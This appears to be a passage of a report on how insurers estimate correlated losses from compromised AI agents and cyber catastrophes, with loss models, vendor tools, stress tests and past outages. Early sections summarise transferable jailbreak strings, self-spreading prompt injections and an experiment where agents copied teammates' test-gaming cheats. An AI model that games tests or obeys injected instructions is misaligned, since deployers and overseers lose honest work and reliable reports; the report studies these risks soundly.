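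The same problem affects a company that has a second model check the first. Suppose each model misses one false invoice in 100. If their misses are unrelated, one in 10,000 gets past both, but if the second model misses half of what the first one misses, one in 200 gets past both.

However, wrong answers on an exam are only indirect evidence of how models respond to attacks. Two models can make all the same mistakes about Colombian law and still respond differently to hidden instructions.

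### Attacks that transfer

More direct evidence comes from attacks that researchers developed on one model and tried on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of nonsense characters that would make a model ignore its safeguards. The strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the researchers couldn't see, succeeding on roughly half of the harmful requests put to GPT-4 but only about 2% of those put to Claude 2. Both models are long out of date, and getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question is easier than getting an agent to pay a thief. Still, the uneven results suggest that an attack on one provider's model may reach some of another provider's customers, but seldom all of them.

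The only attacks on agents in use that Trout and colleagues know of are demonstrations. But that record is short, and anyone who finds an attack that works on many models can wait to use it until agents control more money.

### Spread from agent to agent

A self-spreading prompt injection contains instructions to do something harmful and to copy the injected text into whatever the agent writes next. If the agent writes emails, the text reaches the recipients and any agents that read their mail. Leung and colleagues treat these "AI worms" mainly as a new way to deliver hidden instructions. Trout and colleagues report only proofs of concept, and they expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study failures among groups of agents full time.

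The best measurements of spread come from an experiment without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code to fool it, which was the only way to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. When agents running on one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

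Vaid then let agents see a file of their teammates' earlier work. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) still cheated. If hidden instructions behave similarly, labelling a malicious email as suspicious may not be enough, and the company would have to delete it from everything its agents read.

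In the largest version, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents.

These figures probably overstate how much one bad agent can do. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat, far fewer than 11%, so much of the early cheating must have had another cause. Vaid found one possible cause in a separate test, where 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The comparison of 44% with 2% is also weaker evidence than the experiments in which Vaid decided what each agent saw, because neighbouring agents influence each other.

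The spread of cheating also had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Where honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so no provider can count on its models continuing to resist.

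None of these agents was compromised, and copying a teammate's code is different from following a stranger's instructions. But the experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on what the agents around it have done, which tests of a single agent would miss.

### What keeps losses apart

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* assumes that failures among agents on the same base model are almost perfectly correlated, and it gives no credit for diversification. This is a sensible upper bound but too pessimistic as a forecast, because several things limit how many deployments one flaw can harm.

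Most companies that build applications on these models keep a backup with another provider, according to Trout and colleagues, and providers run several model families that fail in different ways. Leung and colleagues accept diversification as a remedy if the second source is "real rather than nominal", which a company can check by switching to it on an ordinary day. Backups are much better against outages than against compromises. A system switches to its backup when the main model stops answering, but a compromised agent keeps answering normally. If staff do notice and switch, the backup reads the same poisoned invoice with the same permissions, and it can't recover money already lost.

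Differences in permissions are more useful. The wholesaler's agent and a rival's product-description writer may run on the same model, but only the wholesaler can lose money to hidden instructions about bank details. Speed also helps, because a provider that fixes its model can protect all its customers within hours. Trout and colleagues consider rapid patching an underrated benefit of a technology whose parts change every few months. But an update can spread a new fault just as fast. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update about a week after releasing it because it had made the model too flattering.

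An estimator can turn these factors into the share of deployments that a flaw would harm. With invented figures, suppose that 80% of a model's users run the affected version, half of those let the agent both read outside material and act on it, attackers reach 70% of these before the provider fixes the flaw, and the deployer's own controls fail 70% of the time:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196

or about a fifth. Multiplying is safe only if each percentage applies to the group left by the step before. Companies that update slowly, for instance, may also have the weakest controls.

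### A common shock for 1,000 deployers

The simplest way to model shared failures is a common shock, an event that either happens or doesn't in a given year and harms many deployments when it does. Failures from all other causes remain independent across deployments.

Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, and none can lose it twice. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the 1-in-200-year loss is about $19 million, less than twice the average.

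Now suppose that 600 of them share a model. Each year there is a 1% chance that somebody exploits a flaw in it and harms a fifth of them, or 120 deployers. The flaw adds 0.01 × $120 million, or $1.2 million, to the expected loss. To keep the total at $10 million, lower the 600 deployers' individual risk from 1% to 0.8%. The expected loss is then

$4.8 million (individual losses of the 600) + $4 million (the other 400) + $1.2 million (the flaw) = $10 million

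Each deployer is just as likely to suffer a loss as before, so each customer's file is unchanged. But the 1-in-200-year loss is now about $128 million, of which $120 million comes from the flaw and about $8 million from unrelated losses in the same year.

The table adds three variations, each with an expected loss of $10 million.

| | 1-in-200-year loss | Average of the worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|
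| All losses independent | $19m | $20m |
| Flaw with a 1% chance, harming 120 of 600 | $128m | $130m |
| Flaw with a 0.4% chance, harming 120 of 600 | $20m | $107m |
| Three models with 200 users each, each with its own 1% flaw harming 40 | $51m | $55m |
| Flaw with a 1% chance, harming all 600 | $604m | $606m |

In the third row, the 1-in-200-year loss falls from $128 million to $20 million, even though the flaw does as much damage as before and is only two and a half times rarer. If 1,000 typical years are ranked from worst to best, the 1-in-200-year loss is the loss in the sixth-worst year, because no more than five years can exceed it. When the flaw has a 1% chance of occurring each year, ten of those years include it, and the sixth-worst is one of them. When the chance is 0.4%, only four years include it, so the sixth-worst is a year without the flaw but with a lot of bad luck, and the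 measure doesn't reflect the flaw.

As the flaw's chance of striking in a given year rises from 0.49% to 0.51%, the 1-in-200-year loss jumps from about $23 million to about $123 million. The jump is abrupt because losses are well above $100 million in a year when the flaw strikes and rarely much above $20 million in other years.

Tail value at risk, in the last column, is the average loss in the five worst years. When the flaw has a 0.4% chance, the loss is about $128 million in four of those years and about $21 million in the fifth, so the average is $107 million. This average falls gradually as the flaw becomes rarer, which makes it the safer measure for a portfolio with a large shared dependence. Also reporting the 1-in-500-year loss would reveal the problem, since that loss is $128 million in the third row.

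Nobody can measure the difference between an annual probability of 1% and one of 0.4%, because ten years without such an event would be likely in either case (90% and 96%). If an insurer reports only the 1-in-200-year loss, whether it appears to need $128 million or $20 million therefore depends on a guess. The maximum credible loss is at least $128 million in both cases, if a reviewer accepts that the flaw could exist.

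Knowing each customer's risk better doesn't help either. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) simulated a portfolio of agents and found that good risk scores did not fix a premium formula that left out common shocks and the capital needed for the worst years. The scores matched the true risks by design, so inaccurate scores can't explain the formula's failure.

In the three-model row, spreading the 600 deployers evenly among three models cuts the 1-in-200-year loss from $128 million to $51 million. But this assumes that a flaw in one model never affects the others. If more than half of the flaws worked on all three, the chance of losing 120 deployers at once would be back above 0.5%, and the 1-in-200-year loss would be back above $120 million. Evidence on shared errors and transferred attacks matters to an insurer mainly because it bears on what proportion of flaws would work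 on all three models, though it isn't yet enough to determine that proportion.

A common-shock model needs three inputs: who uses the component, how often it fails, and what share of its users each failure harms. Insurers can partly observe who uses what with the vendors' mapping tools, but they have to estimate the rest. Fixing the share harmed at 20% is misleading because a real flaw might harm 2% of users or 60%. Using a range of outcomes instead would make the jump in losses less abrupt. The model also leaves out any shock that nobody thought to include.

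Halving the damage from a flaw can be easier than halving its probability. If the provider patched fast enough to limit attackers to 35% of exposed deployments instead of 70%, the flaw would harm 60 deployers and the 1-in-200-year loss would fall from $128 million to about $69 million.

### Copulas

A copula describes how often deployers' losses occur together, without specifying a cause or changing each deployer's own risk. Gomes suggests copulas for shared shocks to AI services, such as a drop in a model's quality or a prompt injection that spreads widely.

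The most common kind, the Gaussian copula, gives every deployer a hidden score for the year. Part of the score is luck that all deployers share, and the rest is the deployer's own. A deployer has a loss if its score is among the worst 1% of possible scores. If r is the correlation between any two scores, the share of a very large portfolio that suffers a loss in a 1-in-200 year is

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(0.01) + √r × Φ⁻¹(0.995)) / √(1 − r) )

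where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Banks use much the same formula for loan defaults. With r at 0.1, the share is 5.5%, or $55 million for the 1,000 deployers. With r at 0.2, it is 9.5%, or $95 million.

A single correlation is appealing because it replaces a list of scenarios, but it can't describe a rare event that hits many deployers at once. In the common-shock example with a 1% flaw, the losses of two randomly chosen deployers have an average correlation of only 0.014. A Gaussian copula that matches this figure needs an r of about 0.14 and gives a 1-in-200-year loss of roughly $70 million, when the correct figure is $128 million. With the 0.4% flaw, the copula gives about $43 million, when the correct figure is $20 million. Both estimates are wrong even though the copula has the right expected loss and average correlation in each case.

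The correlation between losses (0.014) is easy to confuse with the correlation between hidden scores (0.14). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between models' forecasting errors, but this is unsuitable as r because it measures how similarly models misjudge future events, not how often thieves succeed against two companies in the same year. Using it would give a 1-in-200-year loss of about $445 million.

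Other copulas, such as the t copula, make extreme losses cluster more tightly than the Gaussian copula does. They need at least one more parameter, and Gomes points out that there are no loss data on AI catastrophes to estimate it from. The only substitutes are records of similar failures, such as cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates. A copula is most useful for the correlation that remains after an insurer has listed the shared components it knows about. One source of this correlation could be a court ruling that makes companies liable for more of what their agents do, which would raise the cost of many claims at once without any technical failure.

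### Spread over a network

Harm that passes between agents needs a model like those used for epidemics. The key quantity is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise:

R = contacts × chance that each contact passes the attack on

If R is below 1, the attack dies out, and each initial compromise leads to 1/(1 − R) compromised agents on average, including the first. If R is above 1, the attack may still die out early, but otherwise it reaches a large share of the network.

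Suppose the 600 agents on the shared model exchange messages, each agent writes to ten others while compromised, and each compromise costs $1 million.

| Chance per contact | R | Loss from one initial compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | $2m on average |
| 9% | 0.9 | $10m on average |
| 15% | 1.5 | about $350m if the attack takes hold, which has a chance of about 58% |

Tripling the chance of compromise per contact, from 5% to 15%, multiplies the loss by about 175 if the attack takes hold. An estimate of R (the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise) is therefore almost useless for finding the maximum loss when it is close to 1, and the estimator should calculate the loss for values of R both below and above 1. Fast action is valuable for the same reason. If companies shut down compromised agents in half the time, so that each writes to five others instead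 of ten, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the attack dies out.

The model requires a map of which agents write to which, the chance that an agent obeys instructions from another agent, and the time until somebody intervenes. An insurer might get the map for one large customer from that customer's message logs, but no public map covers agents at different companies. A red team could measure the chance of obeying in a test network. Vaid's figures can't replace that measurement, because the agents in that study copied a shortcut that helped them with a task they already had.

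Simple versions of the model are misleading because they treat all agents as alike. A few agents, such as one that sends invoices to 5,000 customers, may have most of the contacts, and an attack that reaches one of them can spread widely even when the average agent would pass it to nobody. These versions also keep the chance of spread per contact fixed throughout the outbreak. That chance would probably drop to nearly zero once the provider started blocking the attack's text, unless the attacker had told each agent to reword the instructions before passing them on.

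## The tools insurers use to track accumulated exposure

Insurers rarely know which of their customers share a supplier, so many buy that information from specialist vendors, along with a catastrophe model that uses the customer list to estimate losses.

### From a list of policies to a loss for each one

The insurer first uploads its portfolio, which lists each customer's name, industry, revenue and policy terms. The vendor matches each name to the company's internet domains and scans them from outside. Mail records can show who hosts the company's email, and other public traces can reveal its cloud provider and some of its software. Questionnaires fill some of the gaps, and the model fills the rest with assumptions based on what is typical of companies of that size and industry.

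Insurers can map which companies rely on which suppliers. A supplier that many companies rely on is a single point of failure. The map is always incomplete because scans detect little of the software that runs only inside a company's network. Industry codes can also mislead. CyberCube's *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center*, a running commentary on a UK stress test, warned insurers that a large, diversified company may own factories that its code doesn't reflect.

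The computer then simulates many thousands of possible years. For each year, it draws attacks and failures from the event catalogue, randomly determines which users each event hits and how badly, and calculates the loss under each policy. The insurer can add up each year's losses by supplier, by country or across the whole portfolio.

Suppose that an insurer has 2,000 customers and the scans find 500 that use the same logistics software. In one simulated event, criminals hide ransomware in an update. It infects 30% of the users, or 150 companies, and stops each of them for six days at a cost of $200,000 a day in lost profit. The policies don't pay for the first half-day, so $1.1 million of lost profit counts. Recovery adds $400,000 and the deductible takes off $100,000. The insurer pays $1.4 million per company, or $210 million in all. Small changes to these invented inputs move the total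 a long way:

| Change to the example | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|
| None | $210m |
| The scan missed a fifth of the users, and there are really 625 | $263m |
| The ransomware infects 15% of users | $105m |
| Each company stops for 12 days | $390m |

A model that assumed a 15% infection rate and a 12-day stoppage would give $195 million, close to the original figure even though it halves one input and doubles another. Two models with similar totals may therefore differ in nearly all their inputs.

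### What the vendors publish and how far they disagree

The best-known vendors of cyber models are CyberCube, Moody's, Guidewire and Verisk. All four sell the tools they write about, so their publications are partly marketing. CyberCube says that its analytics cover more than 70% of the world's cyber premiums and that three-quarters of the 40 largest cyber insurers use them.

CyberCube describes the structure of its catalogue in some detail. Moody's bought the modelling firm RMS in 2021. RMS and the University of Cambridge had published work in 2016 on five kinds of cyber accumulation: mass data theft, denial-of-service attacks, cloud failure, extortion and interference with financial transactions. Guidewire's model comes from Cyence, a company it bought in 2017 that combined outside scans with economic modelling. Verisk's comes from its subsidiary AIR, whose Hurricane Andrew estimate helped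 establish catastrophe models. AIR also published an open format for recording cyber exposure. Verisk has since advertised help with the UK stress test, including running portfolios through each new scenario. The vendors mainly reserve their event rates and damage assumptions, which affect the result most, for paying clients.

Published loss figures are hard to compare because vendors seldom estimate the same event. In 2017, Lloyd's and Cyence estimated that an extreme attack disrupting cloud services worldwide would cause an average economic loss of about $53 billion. A year later, Lloyd's and AIR estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost the US economy about $7 billion to $15 billion. Most of that difference could come from the geography and the length of the outage, so readers can infer little about the two models from it.

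In 2023, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter used three vendors' models to estimate losses for the global cyber insurance market. The models' 1-in-200-year loss estimates ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion. Because all three covered the same market, the roughly twofold gap probably comes mainly from their assumptions about how often events happen, how far they spread and how much each victim loses. The vendors have revised their models since.

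A factor of two is modest for a 1-in-200-year loss with so little history behind it, and it may understate the uncertainty, since all three vendors learned from the same few large incidents. According to *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026), Rachel Turk, who oversees performance and strategy at Lloyd's, told the market that catastrophe assumptions for cyber are "widely open to interpretation" without historical losses, even before considering AI. Turk advised caution at a time when cyber insurance prices were falling quickly.

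### CyberCube's six families of AI loss

The 2026 framework from Laux and colleagues at CyberCube is an early attempt to extend a cyber catalogue to AI. A compromised agent could appear in nearly all of its six event families:

| Event family | What goes wrong | Where a compromised agent could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a model gathers data or produces output breaks the law | Secrets leak through an AI tool the company never approved |
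| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information | An answer reveals confidential data |
| Automated decision failure | The system acts on its own bad decision | An agent sends out confidential data |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes injury or damage | An attacker steers an agent that runs machinery |
| Adversarial exploitation | AI gives criminals new ways to exploit people and machines | Hidden instructions or poisoned data |
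| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared part of the technology is compromised, withdrawn or breaks down | A poisoned model or a flawed connector affects many firms |

The second and third families differ only in whether a person decides to act on the output. That distinction helps in pricing a single policy but is little help in tracking accumulation. Within the fifth family, Laux and colleagues distinguish attacks tailored to one victim from those that could hit many at once. Their example of the first is a video call with deepfaked colleagues that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million. An AI-enabled worm would be an example of the second. An insurer would have to separate these two kinds of attack before using the family to track accumulation.

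The sixth family contains most of the events that could affect every user of a model at once. Its one real example involved no attacker. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, withdrew it after three days and brought it back on July 1, after weeks of negotiation with the US government. For an insurer, this was an outage, which existing tools can handle fairly well using only a list of users, the length of the outage and the daily cost of doing without the model.

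To estimate the exposure from a compromised model, an insurer needs to know which companies use it and what they use it for. Laux and colleagues concede that a scan can't easily show what each company uses the model for. If 500 of an insurer's customers use one model, 250 of them might let an agent move money, or only 25. At $1 million each, the exposure would be $250 million or $25 million, but the scan would look the same.

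As a remedy, they propose observing companies from the inside, with their consent and more often than a yearly questionnaire allows. Some companies will refuse, and those with the loosest controls may be the most reluctant. A cheaper first step would be to ask each company what it has delegated to its agents, as Zhu proposes. The answers would separate the 25 from the 250, though they wouldn't show whether each company's controls work.

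The framework also includes a grid in which an insurer marks whether each of eleven types of policy covers, excludes or is unclear about each event family. The grid can show where one event would lead to claims under several policies at once. But the framework gives no annual rates or loss figures, and someone would still have to define the specific events in each family to build an event catalogue.

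### What underwriters at Lloyd's expect

Without claims data, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that manage Lloyd's syndicates, asked its members for their opinions. It collected 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters, and announced the results in January 2026 in *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*.

Members could choose from 65 scenarios, and only four attracted enough answers to analyse. The Lloyd's Market Association scored each one out of five for viability, meaning roughly how likely it was to happen, and out of five for magnitude. It then multiplied the two:

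| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall impact, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity: AI gives a client wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 (moderate) |
| Cyber: an AI malfunction takes systems offline | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 (moderate) |
| Accident and health: a self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 (low) |
| Product recall: AI designs or makes a defective product | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 (minimal) |

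The survey's results are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Each scenario needed only six responses to qualify, and none received more than 19. The percentages for the cyber scenario are all multiples of 12.5%, as they would be if eight people had answered. In that case, one different answer would move a result by 12.5 percentage points.

Multiplying the scores is another problem because they are labels ranging from "low value" to "full limit", so a magnitude of four doesn't mean twice the loss of a two. The overall impact can roughly rank the scenarios, but nobody can convert it into money. Magnitude is also relative to the policy limit. For the cyber scenario, 37.5% of respondents expected a loss below 15% of typical limits, while 25% thought it could reach the full limit. For wrong professional advice, 58% thought the loss could reach the full limit.

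Respondents were fairly confident in their customers' precautions, and only 18% of all responses called them inadequate. But this confidence deserves little weight, because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI at all. Many members found the questions hard to answer for that reason.

None of the four scenarios involves an attacker. The Lloyd's Market Association's full list includes several in which criminals use AI and one in which a company is found negligent for an AI security failure after a data breach, but none in which an outsider takes over a company's own agent. The list originally had two entries for accumulation, one for liability and one for property, but the association marked both as removed. The survey therefore measures how worried underwriters were about single claims in 2025 and gives almost no information about how many claims could occur together.

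### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's syndicates, which are separately funded insurers within the market, must also estimate their losses from fixed scenarios. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* makes cyber a compulsory scenario, along with events such as a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake and terrorism. Every syndicate reports its estimated loss from each compulsory event, and Lloyd's adds up the results to estimate the event's cost to the whole market.

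For an earlier round of the exercise, CyberCube designed three cyber scenarios: a power cut caused by a cyberattack, widespread malware and a cloud outage. Syndicates can calculate their losses with CyberCube's software. This saves them effort and makes their estimates easier to compare, but if CyberCube has misjudged how far malware spreads, every syndicate that relies on the software will have the same error in its estimate.

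The Lloyd's *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance* guidance caps the loss from each scenario, including cyber, at a share of the syndicate's required capital plus its expected profit. The gross loss, before reinsurance, may not exceed 80% of that sum, and the final net loss, after reinsurance, may not exceed 30%. Only two of the scenarios that syndicates define themselves are exempt.

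A syndicate with $300 million of required capital and $20 million of expected profit may have a gross loss of at most $256 million and a net loss of at most $96 million from a cyber scenario. If it estimates a gross loss of $240 million, it needs reinsurance that would pay at least $144 million. But these limits apply to estimated losses, and the estimate may be too low. If the true gross loss were $360 million and the reinsurance didn't cover the extra $120 million, the syndicate would lose $216 million, about two-thirds of its capital and expected profit combined. A syndicate that wants to write more business also has a reason to prefer a low estimate.

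Lloyd's is replacing its cyber scenarios. At the end of 2025 it began developing four new ones with selected vendors and the market association, after receiving feedback that the existing ones might no longer be relevant. Syndicates still report on the old scenarios in 2026, but Lloyd's also requires two trial calculations for the new ones, based on policies in force on January 1 and July 1. These dates match those of the main exercise so that everyone can compare losses under the old and new scenarios.

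It is unclear whether any of the four involves AI, because the guidance refers only to changes in the "risk landscape". Wells reports that in May, in the same message that mentioned the refresh, Turk named AI as a complication because attackers use it and it raises questions about cover. Turk did not describe an AI scenario, but did urge the market to push Lloyd's further. A syndicate with many customers on one AI model could respond now by writing its own scenario, without waiting for Lloyd's to require one.

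### A payment-system attack measured in GDP

Lloyd's has also published scenarios to inform governments and businesses about much larger disasters. One, developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, describes an attack that disrupts a major financial payment system and, with it, businesses around the world (Lloyd's, 2023). The estimated loss is $3.5 trillion of global GDP over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of three versions of differing severity, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

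Lloyd's gives the three versions probabilities of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% over the next five years. Multiplying their sum, 3.94%, by $3.5 trillion gives about $138 billion, close to the $140 billion expected loss that Lloyd's reports. But Lloyd's also labels the versions as 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which is correct only if the percentages are annual. A 3.32% chance over five years is equivalent to one event in about 150 years. Anyone who uses the scenario should decide which reading to adopt, because the choice changes the annual rate fivefold.

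The $3.5 trillion estimate measures lost GDP, not insurance claims. It covers output lost across the whole economy over five years, including by companies with no insurance. An insurer pays only its own customers for covered losses, up to their policy limits. Cyber insurers worldwide collected just over $9 billion in premiums in the year before the scenario appeared, and $3.5 trillion is nearly 390 times that. In the 2017 study with Cyence, the extreme cloud attack cost the economy about $53 billion and insurers about $8 billion.

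GDP can also understate a loss. If a thief uses 1,000 payment agents to steal $1.2 billion, the companies and their insurers lose that amount, but GDP may hardly change because the money changes hands and little production stops.

### The UK's live stress test

In May 2026, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) ran a simulated crisis for insurers called the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test (DyGIST). The PRA released the scenario in stages, so participants had to estimate losses with incomplete information, as they would in a real event. The 25 participants, which included the Lloyd's market, wrote more than 80% of the business the PRA regulates, according to the Bank of England's *Update on 2026 DyGIST*.

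The cyber part began with criminals who used AI to trick their way into a company that makes software for manufacturers. According to CyberCube, they then sent out ransomware disguised as an update. Factories stopped across North America and Europe. In the second week, the regulator supplied assumptions about how long the stoppages lasted for companies of different revenues. It also extended the disruption to sectors that depend on the factories, such as retail, transport and construction, and some goods spoiled.

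CyberCube's clients had to find events in its catalogue that resembled this one, choose which customers were exposed and adjust the settings. They still could not settle several questions with any model. For example, some manufacturers had shut down as a precaution without being infected, and whether their insurers owed them anything depended on the wording of each policy. CyberCube advised clients to defend a range of losses instead of a single figure.

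The PRA published the stress test results on November 23. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that no insurer fell below its required capital. The sector began with 183% of the capital it needed, and the largest fall, to 158%, came from the simulated market downturn rather than a disaster. Reinsurance covered about 72% of gross losses across the insured events.

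The ransomware attack caused fairly modest gross losses, but its net losses were in the same range as those of the natural catastrophes. This suggests reinsurers would have absorbed a smaller share of the cyber loss. In a made-up example, a $10 billion hurricane that is 80% reinsured costs insurers $2 billion, and so does a $3 billion cyberattack that is one-third reinsured. An estimator who looks only at gross losses could easily misjudge which kind of event costs insurers more.

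Participants' methods for estimating the cyber loss varied considerably, even though the regulator gave them all the same scenario. They relied heavily on underwriters' judgement, and several told the PRA that they couldn't get enough detail about their customers' technology and suppliers. The PRA has since urged cyber insurers to check whether their brokers pass on enough detail (Hughes, 2026, *Regulator urges cyber insurers to check broker data flows*). Insurers that struggle to learn which software runs a factory will find it harder still to learn what an AI agent there may do.

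Business Quarter reports that the PRA has no plans for another such test before 2029. Insurers may be relieved, since Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, report complaints about the heavy reporting it required. But three years is a long gap when AI models' abilities are growing several-fold each year. A separate exercise could come sooner, as Rees (2026) reported in October, in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, that the Bank was considering one on turmoil caused by AI.

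The criminals in DyGIST used AI to help them get in, so the results don't include a loss from compromised agents. CyberCube's framework and the Lloyd's Market Association's survey don't estimate that loss in dollars either. The closest published estimates come from research such as GovAI's survey on AI-built worms and SaferAI's model of AI-assisted crime, but these also concern attackers' use of AI.

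An insurer that needs an estimate now could adapt the DyGIST scenario. A tampered update to an agent's connector would reach customers in much the same way as the scenario's tampered factory software, so the insurer could keep that part and replace the days of lost production with the money and records each agent can access. It would have to get those amounts from its policyholders, because scans cannot measure them.

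## What cyber catastrophes have shown about the estimates

No takeover of AI agents has yet led to many claims, so the best test of the method is its record on ordinary software. Since 2017, several attacks and outages have each hit many organisations at once, and analysts have published loss estimates for most of them. Insurers absorbed the losses without serious trouble. That could mean the models' estimates are conservative, or only that no very large event has happened yet.

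### Two attacks

In June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. The code, known as NotPetya, spread by itself through company networks and scrambled files. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying didn't bring the files back. The hackers were targeting Ukraine, but the damage spread to multinationals with offices there, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Infections turned up in more than 60 countries, though sources don't agree on how many organisations were hit.

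Hampden, which advises investors at Lloyd's, gives a total loss of $10 billion and an insured loss above $3 billion. Both figures come from PCS, a Verisk unit that compiles loss estimates for insurers. *The July 2024 global IT outage*, by the insurance broker Howden, implies an insured loss of about 7% of that year's cyber premiums. Premiums were then about $4 billion worldwide, so 7% is roughly $300 million, a tenth of PCS's insured figure.

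Howden probably counted only claims on cyber policies, but most of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. Some of those claims ended up in court. A model that covered only cyber policies would have missed about nine-tenths of what NotPetya cost insurers, even if it had simulated the attack perfectly.

In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to get into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles payments and insurance claims for much of the US health system. The remote-access portal they used did not require multi-factor authentication. The attackers stole data on about 190 million people and locked the company's systems with ransomware. For weeks, thousands of hospitals, pharmacies and doctors struggled to get paid. UnitedHealth put its 2024 costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion, which excludes losses at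 the hospitals and pharmacies.

Artemis' *PCS designates Change Healthcare & MOVEit as cyber catastrophe loss events* (2024) reports that PCS expected the insured loss to exceed $250 million. That is the minimum loss for PCS to call an event a cyber catastrophe, so the true figure could be much higher.

### Outages from 2024 to 2026

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update had 21 input fields where the receiving software expected 20 (Actuarial Review). Guy Carpenter (2024) estimated that the crash affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, but those companies included many large airlines, banks and hospitals.

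Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion from the CrowdStrike outage. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* notes that this covers only Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion. The worldwide total must have been higher, since the estimate leaves out smaller companies and most foreign ones.

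Three more outages followed within a month in late 2025. On October 20, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, tried to update the same data at the same moment, and the effects lasted up to 12 hours. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected more than 70,000 organisations. On October 29, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and apps for Microsoft's cloud customers. A software bug had stopped Microsoft's check for such mistakes from working.

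The third outage began on November 18 at Cloudflare, whose network handles about a fifth of web traffic. Prince traces it to a change in database permissions and rules out an attack in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. TechInformed explains that the change put duplicate entries into a file Cloudflare uses to detect bots, which made the file too big for the software that loads it. Forrester's *Cloudflare's Outage* puts the cost to all affected businesses at more than $250 million. Most of that is lost sales at shops that use Shopify. Some customers will have come back later, so even this figure may overstate lost profit.

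The newest case is a Microsoft 365 outage. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reported in November an estimate by Euler ILS, which manages investments in insurance risk, that insurers might lose $100 million to $1 billion. That is far below the level at which investors in cyber catastrophe bonds would start to lose money. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 was much larger, but it had a single victim, so it hardly tests a model of how losses accumulate across many victims.

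A dash in the table means that there is no reliable figure.

| Event | Cause | Organisations hit | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive code in a software update | No agreed count | $10bn (PCS) | Above $3bn (PCS) |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Ransomware at a payments hub | Thousands of healthcare providers | $3.1bn for UnitedHealth alone (UnitedHealth) | Above $250m (PCS) |
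| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | Under 1% of insured companies (Guy Carpenter) | $5.4bn for the Fortune 500 (Parametrix) | $270m to $3bn (five estimates) |
| AWS, October 2025 | Two systems changed the same data | Over 70,000 (CyberCube) | – | $38m to $581m (CyberCube) |
| Azure, October 2025 | Mistaken configuration | – | – | – |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file | – | Above $250m (Forrester) | – |
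| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Service outage | – | – | $100m to $1bn (Euler ILS) |

### The $5 billion to $15 billion outage

Rosanes (2026) gives a much larger figure for November 2025 in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, writing that an outage at a major technology provider cost between $5 billion and $15 billion. Rosanes doesn't name the provider, which was presumably Cloudflare, and credits the figure to "industry assessments", adding that the reinsurer Munich Re cited the event. But the figure doesn't appear in *Cyber insurance* (2026), Munich Re's review of cyber losses and threats.

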